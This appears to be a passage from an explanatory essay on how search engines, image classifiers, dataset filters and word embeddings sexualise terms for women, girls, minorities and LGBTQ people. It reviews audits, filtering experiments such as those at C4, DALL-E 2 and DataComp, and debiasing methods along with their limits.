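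Google itself gave the 30% figure for "unexpected shocking results" in general, and said only that the improvement had been especially effective for searches about ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender. Either way, the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, since a 30% fall could leave seven of every ten explicit results in place. Google also measured its own product and did not describe its method.

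The announcement is more useful on causes. Google wrote that creators "sometimes use benign terms to label explicit or suggestive content", and that the most common content matching a search may not be what the user wants. This describes in everyday language co-occurrence and representation bias, and no other company's reply comes as close to naming them. However, the statement is about search in general and doesn't analyze what went wrong with "Latina teenager".

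### Worse service for advertisers

Advertisers use Google's Keyword Planner to find search terms to advertise beside. In 2020, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, entered "Black girls" and received 435 suggestions. Google's filter flagged 203 of them (47%) as "adult ideas", and many of the rest would also have led to pornography. Most suggestions for "Latina girls" and "Asian girls" were pornographic too.

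An organisation that wanted to reach Black girls, say to advertise a coding club, would have found little of use in the list. It was also demeaning, though few people outside marketing would have seen it.

"White girls" and "White boys" returned no suggestions, so there were no suggestions about White people to check for pornographic terms. The Markup concluded that Google's systems had exempted White people from sexualisation. Google didn't explain the blank results, so they are weak evidence for this. Someone might have blocked those two phrases earlier, for instance.

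The tool's suggestions for "Black boys", "Latino boys" and "Asian boys" were also mainly pornographic. Combining an ethnicity with a word for young people of either gender was enough to make this tool produce sexual suggestions.

LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, thought the tool reflected what was on the internet. She said pornography companies had probably put more content online that Google could connect to "Black girls" than publishers had for young Black women. Noble was more critical, pointing out that Black communities had plenty of their own sites, which search engines failed to pick up.

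Shambo's explanation amounts to co-occurrence and is plausible. Users' searches are another likely cause, because advertisers would want the tool to suggest phrases that people type.

Google removed the terms and said that its filters "did not work as intended" and that it wouldn't necessarily have approved adverts using the terms. It then appears to have blocked suggestions for every combination of an ethnicity with "girls" or "boys". This removed the pornographic suggestions but left the coding club with no suggestions at all.

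### Lost visibility: filters for pictures

Social networks use NSFW classifiers to decide which posts to remove or show to fewer people. Users call it shadowbanning when a network reduces a post's reach without notice, and the person who posted it may never find out.

In 2023, journalists at the Guardian tested software from several large companies that scores images for raciness. The Story Exchange, a news site about women in business, describes one of their experiments. The journalists posted two pictures on LinkedIn, one of women in underwear and one of men in underwear. Microsoft's software gave the women's picture a raciness score of 96% and the men's 14%. After an hour, the women's picture had 8 views and the men's had 655.

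The gap in views is striking, but it comes from a single pair of pictures. A test with 20 pairs, in random order, would have been far more convincing. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, so it is plausible that LinkedIn used similar software, but the experiment doesn't show that it did. The Story Exchange includes no reply from either company.

Some women's income depends on how many people see their posts. The photographer Bec Wood, who documents pregnancy and breastfeeding, told the Guardian that she had to censor some of her pictures to keep Instagram from restricting them. Carolina Are, a pole-dance instructor, found that her pictures did not appear under #FemaleFitness, while #MaleFitness was full of "oily dudes".

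Academic audits provide much larger samples. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three classifiers on two collections of pictures that they took to be safe: about 11,100 from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), which come from the web, and about 11,600 from MSCOCO, a standard research set. Any picture that a classifier flagged therefore counted as a mistake. The table shows how often each one wrongly flagged pictures of women and men:

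| | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

LAION's classifier flagged women in GCC 28 times as often as men. Most of the wrongly flagged women in the two collections were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. Maps of which parts of a picture most affected the output of LAION's classifier showed that it relied mainly on women's faces. In one picture, it ignored a man who was wearing much less than the woman beside him.

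The 18.5% figure may be somewhat too high, because nobody had checked that every GCC picture was innocent, and Leu and colleagues mention that some had a more sexual tone. The other gaps are far smaller. For Stable Diffusion's checker, the difference in GCC was 1.4 percentage points, too little to explain the gap between girls and boys in the generator experiments described earlier.

The table also gives a clue about causes, because LAION's classifier and Stable Diffusion's checker start from the same kind of CLIP vector for each picture but process it differently. The checker computes how close the vector is to 17 sexual concepts expressed in words, while LAION's classifier passes it to a small network trained on about 242,000 examples.

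The examples used to train LAION's classifier, and the way people or programs labelled them, are a more likely cause of its bias than sexualised words in captions. Bias from captions should show up most clearly in the checker, which relies directly on CLIP's links between words and pictures. Yet the checker treats women and men almost equally in MSCOCO, and its typical mistakes involve sausages, bananas and doughnuts. The cause isn't certain, because the two programs also use different thresholds.

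In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), three classifiers with similar designs gave significantly different results on the same artworks. The study suggests that differences in their training pictures and labels may be responsible.

All three classifiers that Leu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people, the opposite of the pattern in search results. For LAION's classifier on the GCC collection, the rates were 8.4% and 1.9%. Leu and colleagues advise caution because the collections contain about eight times as many pictures of light-skinned people. Still, systems may differ in which women they sexualise.

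These errors can also affect the data used to train later models. If a developer used LAION's classifier to remove pornography from the GCC pictures, the number of men for every woman would rise from 1.75 to about 2.14. The next model would have fewer ordinary pictures of women to learn from.

### Lost visibility: websites and hashtags

Filters can also hide whole websites. In *What to do if your site is incorrectly flagged as explicit*, a guide for site owners, Google acknowledges that SafeSearch, its filter for explicit results, may wrongly flag sites about sex education, lingerie and massage. Google turns SafeSearch on by default for account holders under 18, so these errors may hide sex education sites from the people who presumably need them most.

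An owner who fixes a problem should wait two to three months before asking for a review, because the classifiers need that long to process the site again. A small lingerie shop could lose customers for a whole season while it waits.

The guide lists several possible causes besides vocabulary. Owners may have marked harmless pages as adult or added an age check that blocks Google's crawler. They may also have let strangers post explicit comments, in which case co-occurrence is a plausible cause, because the spammers' words appear on the same page as the owner's. Sex-education pages necessarily share some vocabulary with pornography, but the guide doesn't say whether this affects the classifiers.

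In January 2025, User Mag's *Instagram blocked teens from searching LGBTQ-related content for months* reported that Instagram had been hiding posts tagged #lesbian, #bisexual, #gay, #trans and dozens of similar terms from anyone with its "sensitive content" filter on. Teenagers have the filter on by default, so they couldn't find the posts.

Meta, which owns Instagram, reversed the restrictions after User Mag asked about them. In a reply quoted by Net Influencer, a spokesperson said that the terms "were mistakenly restricted" and that Meta does not consider LGBTQ+ terms sensitive. The company didn't say whether the mistake came from a hand-written list or from software that had learned which hashtags accompany sexual posts.

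Co-occurrence with pornographic text is a plausible explanation for Instagram hiding #lesbian, given what happened with "lesbienne". It is a poor explanation for #nonbinary, which Instagram also hid, because the word is not common in pornographic titles. A rule that covered LGBTQ terms as a group would explain both.

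## Experiments that remove text or alter the model

Most of the evidence so far is correlational, so it doesn't prove that pornographic pages cause models to link "teen" and "webcam" with sexual content. Deleting those pages and retraining the model would test this directly. Developers already delete pages and adjust vectors to make models cleaner, and these changes also serve as experiments when someone measures the results.

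Nobody appears to have published such a test for "webcam" or "girl", but researchers have run similar tests on other associations, mostly to do with gender.

### Tracing an association to documents

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, looked for the articles that lead GloVe to associate men with science and women with the arts. They used 20 years of the New York Times and a smaller collection from Simple English Wikipedia, and defined a document's contribution as

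contribution = WEAT score with the document − WEAT score without it

Measuring each article's contribution to the score directly would mean retraining GloVe without that article. This wouldn't work, because a typical article changes the score by less than the random differences between training runs. The researchers instead estimated each contribution with a program that subtracts the article's co-occurrences from GloVe's table, then calculates how far the affected word vectors would move if everything else stayed fixed. To check the estimates, they removed whole sets of articles, retrained GloVe several times and compared the real scores with the predicted ones. The two correlated almost perfectly, with an r² of at least 0.985.

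The New York Times vectors began with a score of 1.14. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to that score, 0.07% of the collection, reversed the association. In the Wikipedia collection, removing ten articles cut the score by 40%. Brunet and colleagues picked articles for their effect on GloVe, but removing the top 10,000 from the Times collection also lowered word2vec's score, from 1.35 to 0.11.

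Removing the articles changed a score significantly for 38 of the 40 targeted sets, but for only 2 of the 36 sets chosen at random.

So a fraction of one per cent of a collection can control an association. Pornographic pages, at one or two per cent of a crawl, could plausibly do the same to "webcam". Some of the most influential articles contained no word from the science or arts lists, only related words. When Brunet and colleagues instead picked ten Wikipedia articles by their effect on PMI scores, removing them lowered the GloVe score by 4% rather than 40%. A filter that deletes only pages where "girl" appears near an obscene word might therefore miss influential pages.

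The reversal is partly due to a weakness of WEAT, though. Many of the influential articles concerned astronomy or contained the word "hers", because "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their lists and so their vectors are the easiest to change. Deleting pages should affect "webcam" and "teen" more than "girl", which is much more common.

### Filters for web text

Linguists were deleting pornography from web collections years before anyone tested word vectors for bias. In 2007, Ferraresi, Zanchetta and colleagues built ukWaC, a collection of about two billion words from British websites. *Introducing and evaluating ukWaC, a very large web-derived corpus of English* describes how they removed pornography from it. They crawled some pornographic sites, listed the words that were very frequent there, and discarded every page that contained at least three different words from the list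 or ten occurrences of listed words in total.

Their reason, which was unrelated to bias, was that pornographic pages tend to contain long machine-generated passages. These passages are probably meant to trap search engines and are useless for studying English.

Another of their rules may also have removed a lot of pornography. Every page needed at least 30 function words (such as "the" and "of"), with at least ten different ones among them, and function words had to make up a quarter of the text. A page of video titles would probably fail, since "teen" is more common than "the" in the Pornhub titles that Mach collected.

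Ferraresi and colleagues don't report how many pages the pornography rule removed, and they didn't measure its effect on the meaning of any word. They did compare ukWaC's vocabulary with that of the British National Corpus, a traditional collection of books, newspapers and speech. The nouns most typical of ukWaC, such as "website", "students" and "nhs", concerned the web, education and public services. That suggests pornography doesn't dominate the remaining text, but a list of the most distinctive words would not reveal smaller amounts.

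The makers of C4, a cleaned-up subset of Common Crawl, used a harsher rule. They removed every page that contained any word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without this step to see what the rule had deleted. They used a program to sort 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, health, law and politics.

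The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be harmless. Several of the harmless pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is small, but most of the pages in it were sexual or offensive, as one would expect from the way pornographic sites use "lesbian".

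Dodge and colleagues also used software to estimate each page's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some slang-filled spam as African American English. The gap is still very wide, and the researchers advise against using blocklists at all.

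C4's blocklist removes every page that contains a listed word, so word vectors trained on C4 would include no vector for "porn", and nobody could compute how close "girl" is to it. A standard association test that uses such words would find nothing, even if the remaining pages still linked "girl" to "webcam" and "pics".

A list of website addresses avoids some of these problems. The collection in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) uses a list of about 3.7 million adult addresses. People and software add to the list two or three times a week, mainly so that schools can control internet access. A clinic's page about contraception stays in whatever words it uses, as long as its address isn't listed. But the list also covers some social networks where users may post adult material, and it misses new spam sites, as well as gambling and sex adverts on news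 pages.

### Filters for pictures

OpenAI ran the most informative filtering experiment before releasing its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company trained classifiers to recognise sexual and violent pictures and set them to remove nearly all of these, even if that meant removing many acceptable pictures too. The classifiers removed about 5% of the training data, and most of the removed pictures didn't break OpenAI's rules.

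To see what the filters did, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced fewer explicit pictures when someone asked for them. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more men than women, while the filtered copy produced almost only men.

OpenAI found a possible explanation in the captions, where filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% but that of "man" by only 6%. It suspected both that a larger share of the web's pictures of women than of men are sexual and that the classifiers flag women too readily. LAION's NSFW classifier did flag women too readily.

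OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the surviving pictures more influence. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full data or the filtered data, and gave each picture in the filtered data a weight:

weight = P(full data) / P(filtered data)

If the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 probability of coming from the full data, the picture's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so it counts as four pictures in training. The kinds of pictures that the filter removed most often get the highest weights. OpenAI used a simple classifier because a very good one would have learned to recognise the filter's exact decisions instead of broad categories such as pictures of women.

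Reweighting brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" to within about 1% of their original values without restoring the sexual pictures that the filter had removed. When OpenAI trained the filtered copy of GLIDE further with these weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered copy on the biased examples. Reweighting should also strengthen the link between "woman" and ordinary pictures, though OpenAI didn't test that. It couldn't repair the bias in the original data, because it was meant only to undo the bias that the filter had added.

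A year later, OpenAI reported in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that it had loosened the broad filters for sexual pictures and used narrower ones for graphic material, partly because the broad filters had biased the model against generating women. An early version of DALL·E 3 then sometimes produced suggestive pictures, especially of women, in response to innocent prompts, such as one for a person enjoying a picnic in the park.

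OpenAI dealt with this after training. A classifier checks each finished picture, and if it looks racy, the system runs the prompt again while steering the generator away from whatever triggered the classifier. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke unwanted racy pictures, the rate fell to 0.7%. The card doesn't give the rate before the change, and looser filters may not have caused the problem. Because the fix works on outputs, the generator may well still associate women with suggestive pictures. This would fit Shane Jones's complaint about Microsoft's Copilot Designer, which used the same model.

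Filters that have nothing to do with sex can also change who appears in the data. The makers of DataComp, another large collection of pictures and captions, used CLIP to discard badly matched pairs, as LAION had done. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool, keeping the 30% with the highest similarity between picture and caption.

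The filter rejected captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "transgender" much more often than captions with other identity words, although nobody had designed it to detect offensive content. Face-recognition software found 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Among women, the filter removed mainly older ones. Girls and very young women passed more often than boys and young men of the same ages. These figures are approximate because the software guessed gender and age from about 11,000 pictures, each showing a single face.

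Captions that combined "Asian" or "Latina" with a word for women passed the CLIP filter more often than captions that combined the same ethnicity with a word for men. A filter built on CLIP favours image-caption pairs that fit the associations CLIP has already learned, so the difference may reflect one model's associations being passed on to the next. The filtering also discarded harmless captions about gay people, while many pictures from pornographic sites, including explicit ones, passed both DataComp's NSFW filter and the CLIP filter.

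Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, looked for the effects of such choices by running 26 association tests on 131 finished CLIP models. They compared the results by training data, design and size, and only the choice of training data made a significant difference. The average effect size was 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION's data than for those trained on CC12M, a collection whose makers had replaced people's names with the word "person". It was 0.36 higher for DataComp and 0.61 higher for collections that a neural network had selected to make models more accurate.

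Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues conclude that filtering for accuracy makes bias worse, but two problems weaken their evidence. All 26 tests measure how strongly a model links things with pleasantness or unpleasantness, and some compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. A model that has learned more about the world should score higher on those, so an average that mixes them with tests of race, gender and age can rise without any increase in prejudice. The training collections also differ in much more than their filters. A fairer comparison would train one model on a pool of data and another on a filtered version of it, as OpenAI did. It would also include a test for sexual content.

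### What heavy filtering deletes

A stricter filter doesn't necessarily make a word less sexualised, because the word's meaning depends on the balance between pornographic and ordinary uses, and filters remove both. Suppose 1,000 pages in a crawl mention "lesbian", and 600 of them are pornographic. A careful filter that removes 90% of the pornographic pages and 5% of the ordinary ones leaves 440 pages, of which about 14% are pornographic. A stricter but cruder filter that removes 95% of the pornographic pages and 60% of the ordinary ones leaves 190, of which about 16% are pornographic.

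| | pornographic pages | ordinary pages | pornographic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| careful filter | 60 | 380 | 14% |
| crude filter | 30 | 160 | 16% |

The crude filter deletes more pornography, but pornography still makes up a slightly larger share of the pages that remain, because the filter also deletes most of the pages by and about lesbians. The numbers are invented. Dodge and colleagues' figures can't replace them because those figures show the share of deleted pages that were harmless, not the share of harmless pages that C4 lost.

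Filtering can also make a model work less well for the people whose pages it removes. Dodge and colleagues expect language models to perform poorly on text from and about minorities whose writing is missing from the training data, which would make services such as translation and search less useful to them. A model trained on little text about contraception or sexual health will presumably answer teenagers' questions about them less well. The DALL-E 2 experiment shows that deleting sexual pictures from the training data can make women rarer in thepictures a model generates, even those unrelated to sex.

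Developers still have reason to filter out pornography. Without filtering, most of the pages that mention some words might be pornographic, and "lesbian" could easily be one of those words. But a filter's mistakes on ordinary pages matter as much as the pornography it catches. Classifiers that read the whole page, such as GPT-4o, which distinguished clinical guides from pornography in an audit, should do better than lists of forbidden words. Reweighting can make up for some of the remaining losses if enough ordinary pages survive the filter.

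### Subtracting a gender direction

Altering finished vectors takes far less work than cleaning the text and training again. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) proposed the best-known method in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They wanted to make neutral words such as "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she", while preserving the gender of words such as "queen" and "father" and keeping related words close together.

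The method starts by finding a gender direction. A program takes ten pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracts one vector from the other in each pair, and finds the single direction that best sums up the differences. Call it g, and give it a length of 1. Each neutral word's vector v then becomes

v′ = v − (v · g) g

The dot product v · g measures how far the word's vector extends along the gender direction, and the formula subtracts that much. A further step makes every neutral word equally close to both members of pairs like "she" and "he".

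In this invented example, each vector has three numbers, and the first measures the lean towards women. The gender direction is then g = (1, 0, 0).

| | before | after |
|---|---|---|
| webcam | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0) |
| nude | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.64, 0.48) |
| cosine between them | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Both words lose all their gender lean but stay almost as close to each other as before, because most of their similarity came from the other two numbers. Gender debiasing could therefore make "webcam" neutral between "he" and "she" and still leave it close to obscene words.

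A developer could instead try to subtract a sexual direction. This is harder to find than a gender direction: "she" and "he" differ mainly in gender, but an obscene word has no counterpart that differs from it only in being decent. Subtraction would also damage words with a legitimate sexual sense, such as "escort" and "contraception", unless the developer exempted them.

### ConceptNet's correction

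The makers of ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge about words, tried to correct for pornography in their word vectors. These vectors, called Numberbatch, combine the database with existing vectors such as GloVe and word2vec. In an article for Luminoso, a text-analysis company that uses Numberbatch in its products, the developer Robyn Speer writes that "completely ordinary words describing people" take on another meaning in text written to attract people searching for pornography. Speer calls this representation bias, using Suresh and Guttag's term, and says it is one of the effects the company corrects for.

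This account is valuable because it comes from someone who ran into the problem while building software, two or three years before the GloVe groups of 2022 made it widely known. But the article doesn't list the words, describe the correction or give any before-and-after figures. ConceptNet's release notes for the 2019 version also mention "algorithmic de-biasing" as one step in building Numberbatch, with a warning that this step is insufficient and that users should test their own systems for harm. Speer thinks that even the word "de-biasing" implies too much.

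Independent evidence comes from Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*. They trained a simple classifier to tell positive words from negative ones by their vectors, then applied it to words for nationalities and religions. In a fair set of vectors, every nationality would look equally negative. Their score measures the distance from that ideal:

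score = Σ pᵢ × log(t × pᵢ)

There are t nationalities, and pᵢ is nationality i's share of the total negativity. If all the shares are equal, each is 1/t and the score is 0.

| | GloVe | word2vec | Numberbatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| nationalities | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| religions | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Numberbatch did far better than GloVe on both. The debiasing step may not explain the whole difference, because Numberbatch also draws on different sources, and Sweeney and Najafian attribute its fairness to the mixture of curated texts. They didn't test sexual associations. ConceptNet publishes the code that builds the vectors, so anyone could run it with and without the debiasing step and compare the neighbours of "girl" and "teen".

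### Clusters that survive debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that debiased vectors can keep most of the pattern that debiasing was meant to remove. They tested Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and a version of GloVe whose training pushes gender information into the last number of each vector, so that users can delete it. For each, they took the 500 words that had leaned most towards women and the 500 that had leaned most towards men, leaving out words with a gender by definition. Then they asked k-means to sort the debiased vectors into two groups:

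| | before debiasing | after debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| gender-neutral GloVe | 100% | 85.6% |

The percentages measure how well the two groups matched the words' original gender leanings. Random sorting would score about 50%. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

A classifier trained on 1,000 words could also recover the original gender leanings of 4,000 others, with 89% accuracy for Bolukbasi and colleagues' vectors and 97% for gender-neutral GloVe. Software that screens job applications could in principle pick up the same clues without using the word "she".

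Some of this grouping is legitimate. The most female words in the test included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which share a subject as well as a gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made the same point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean towards men but would belong together anyway. A perfect method would therefore leave the figures above 50%, and nobody knows what the right figure is. But Gonen and Goldberg's results show that a word's lean towards "he" or "she" is a poor measure of how much of the pattern remains.

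The GloVe evidence for sexualised associations with "girl" and "webcam" consists of groups of words, so a method that leaves most groups intact will probably leave the obscene ones intact too.

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, subtracted more than one direction from GloVe, word2vec and fastText. They removed the directions one after another, starting with the one that explains the most of the difference between gender pairs. The first direction explains about 48% of that difference, and the first ten together explain over 93%.

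Subtracting the first direction brought the neutral words' lean towards "he" or "she" close to zero in all three sets. WEAT scores fell more slowly, differed between the sets and sometimes rose again as more directions were subtracted. Words also lost more and more of their old neighbours, including useful ones. Seven years after Gonen and Goldberg's paper, stronger subtraction still damages the vectors before it reliably removes the associations. Changing the training text avoids this problem because it alters the co-occurrences that produce the groups.

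### Do association scores predict behaviour?

All these remedies are meant to lower a score, on the assumption that a lower score means a better product. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this assumption for static vectors in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They compared WEAT scores with the behaviour of software built on the vectors, such as whether it misses more cases for one gender than the other. The scores did not reliably predict the behaviour. They advise developers who want to reduce bias to test the application itself instead of relying on WEAT.

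One possible reason is that the score and the application can concern different things. A WEAT score for careers and families has no obvious bearing on which tweets a program labels as hateful. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) also points out that the harm a WEAT score measures is much less clear than the harm to people when a hate-speech detector wrongly censors their posts in African American English.

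In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found a similar result for fine-tuned models, which learn from general text and then train further on examples of one task. In two classification tasks, reducing the model's association scores before fine-tuning did little to make the finished classifier less discriminatory. Biases in the task's examples explained the outcome better. The original training still had some influence, because simple changes to how often words appeared together in those examples didn't help either.

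One contrary result comes from image-text models. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between association scores and biased behaviour in two CLIP models and a similar model, BLIP-2. In one experiment, the researchers scored how much closer each of a thousand pictures of Black women's faces lay to 25 very pleasant words than to 25 very unpleasant ones. They then had the model pick the 500 best-matching sentences for each face from about 20,000, all of the form "This is the word happy", and averaged the pleasantness of the words. For faces with lower scores, the model picked less pleasant words. The researchers repeated this for six groups of people, matching both pictures to text and text to pictures.

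Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues mainly attribute the difference from earlier work to the lack of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can teach a model new associations or override old ones, but these models produced their results directly from their vectors.

The association score and retrieval are also linked for a less impressive reason, which is that both rely on similar cosines. Retrieval ranks sentences by the cosine between picture and text, and the association score averages the same kind of cosine, so a face that lies close to the 25 most unpleasant words will almost inevitably retrieve other unpleasant words. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues reply that the link isn't automatic, since the correlation varied between groups and fell to about 0.5 for Asian and Black men in one of BLIP-2's tests. But 0.5 is still a fairly strong correlation, and 42 of their 114 correlations are baseline checks,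 such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words.

The study also compares pictures within one model, so it shows which faces will retrieve unpleasant words but not whether lowering the model's score would make a product fairer. Steed and colleagues did lower such scores, and their classifiers hardly improved.

How well a score for the vectors predicts a product's behaviour depends on how directly the product uses them. A picture search that ranks results by CLIP's cosines would probably reproduce a sexualised association with "Latina" quite faithfully. A score for CLIP alone predicts less about Stable Diffusion, whose image network has associations of its own. A chat assistant has had much further training, so its score may predict very little about its answers. None of these studies tested sexual associations, and a product can change while its vectors stay the same, as when Google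 improved its results for "lesbienne" by altering how it ranked pages.
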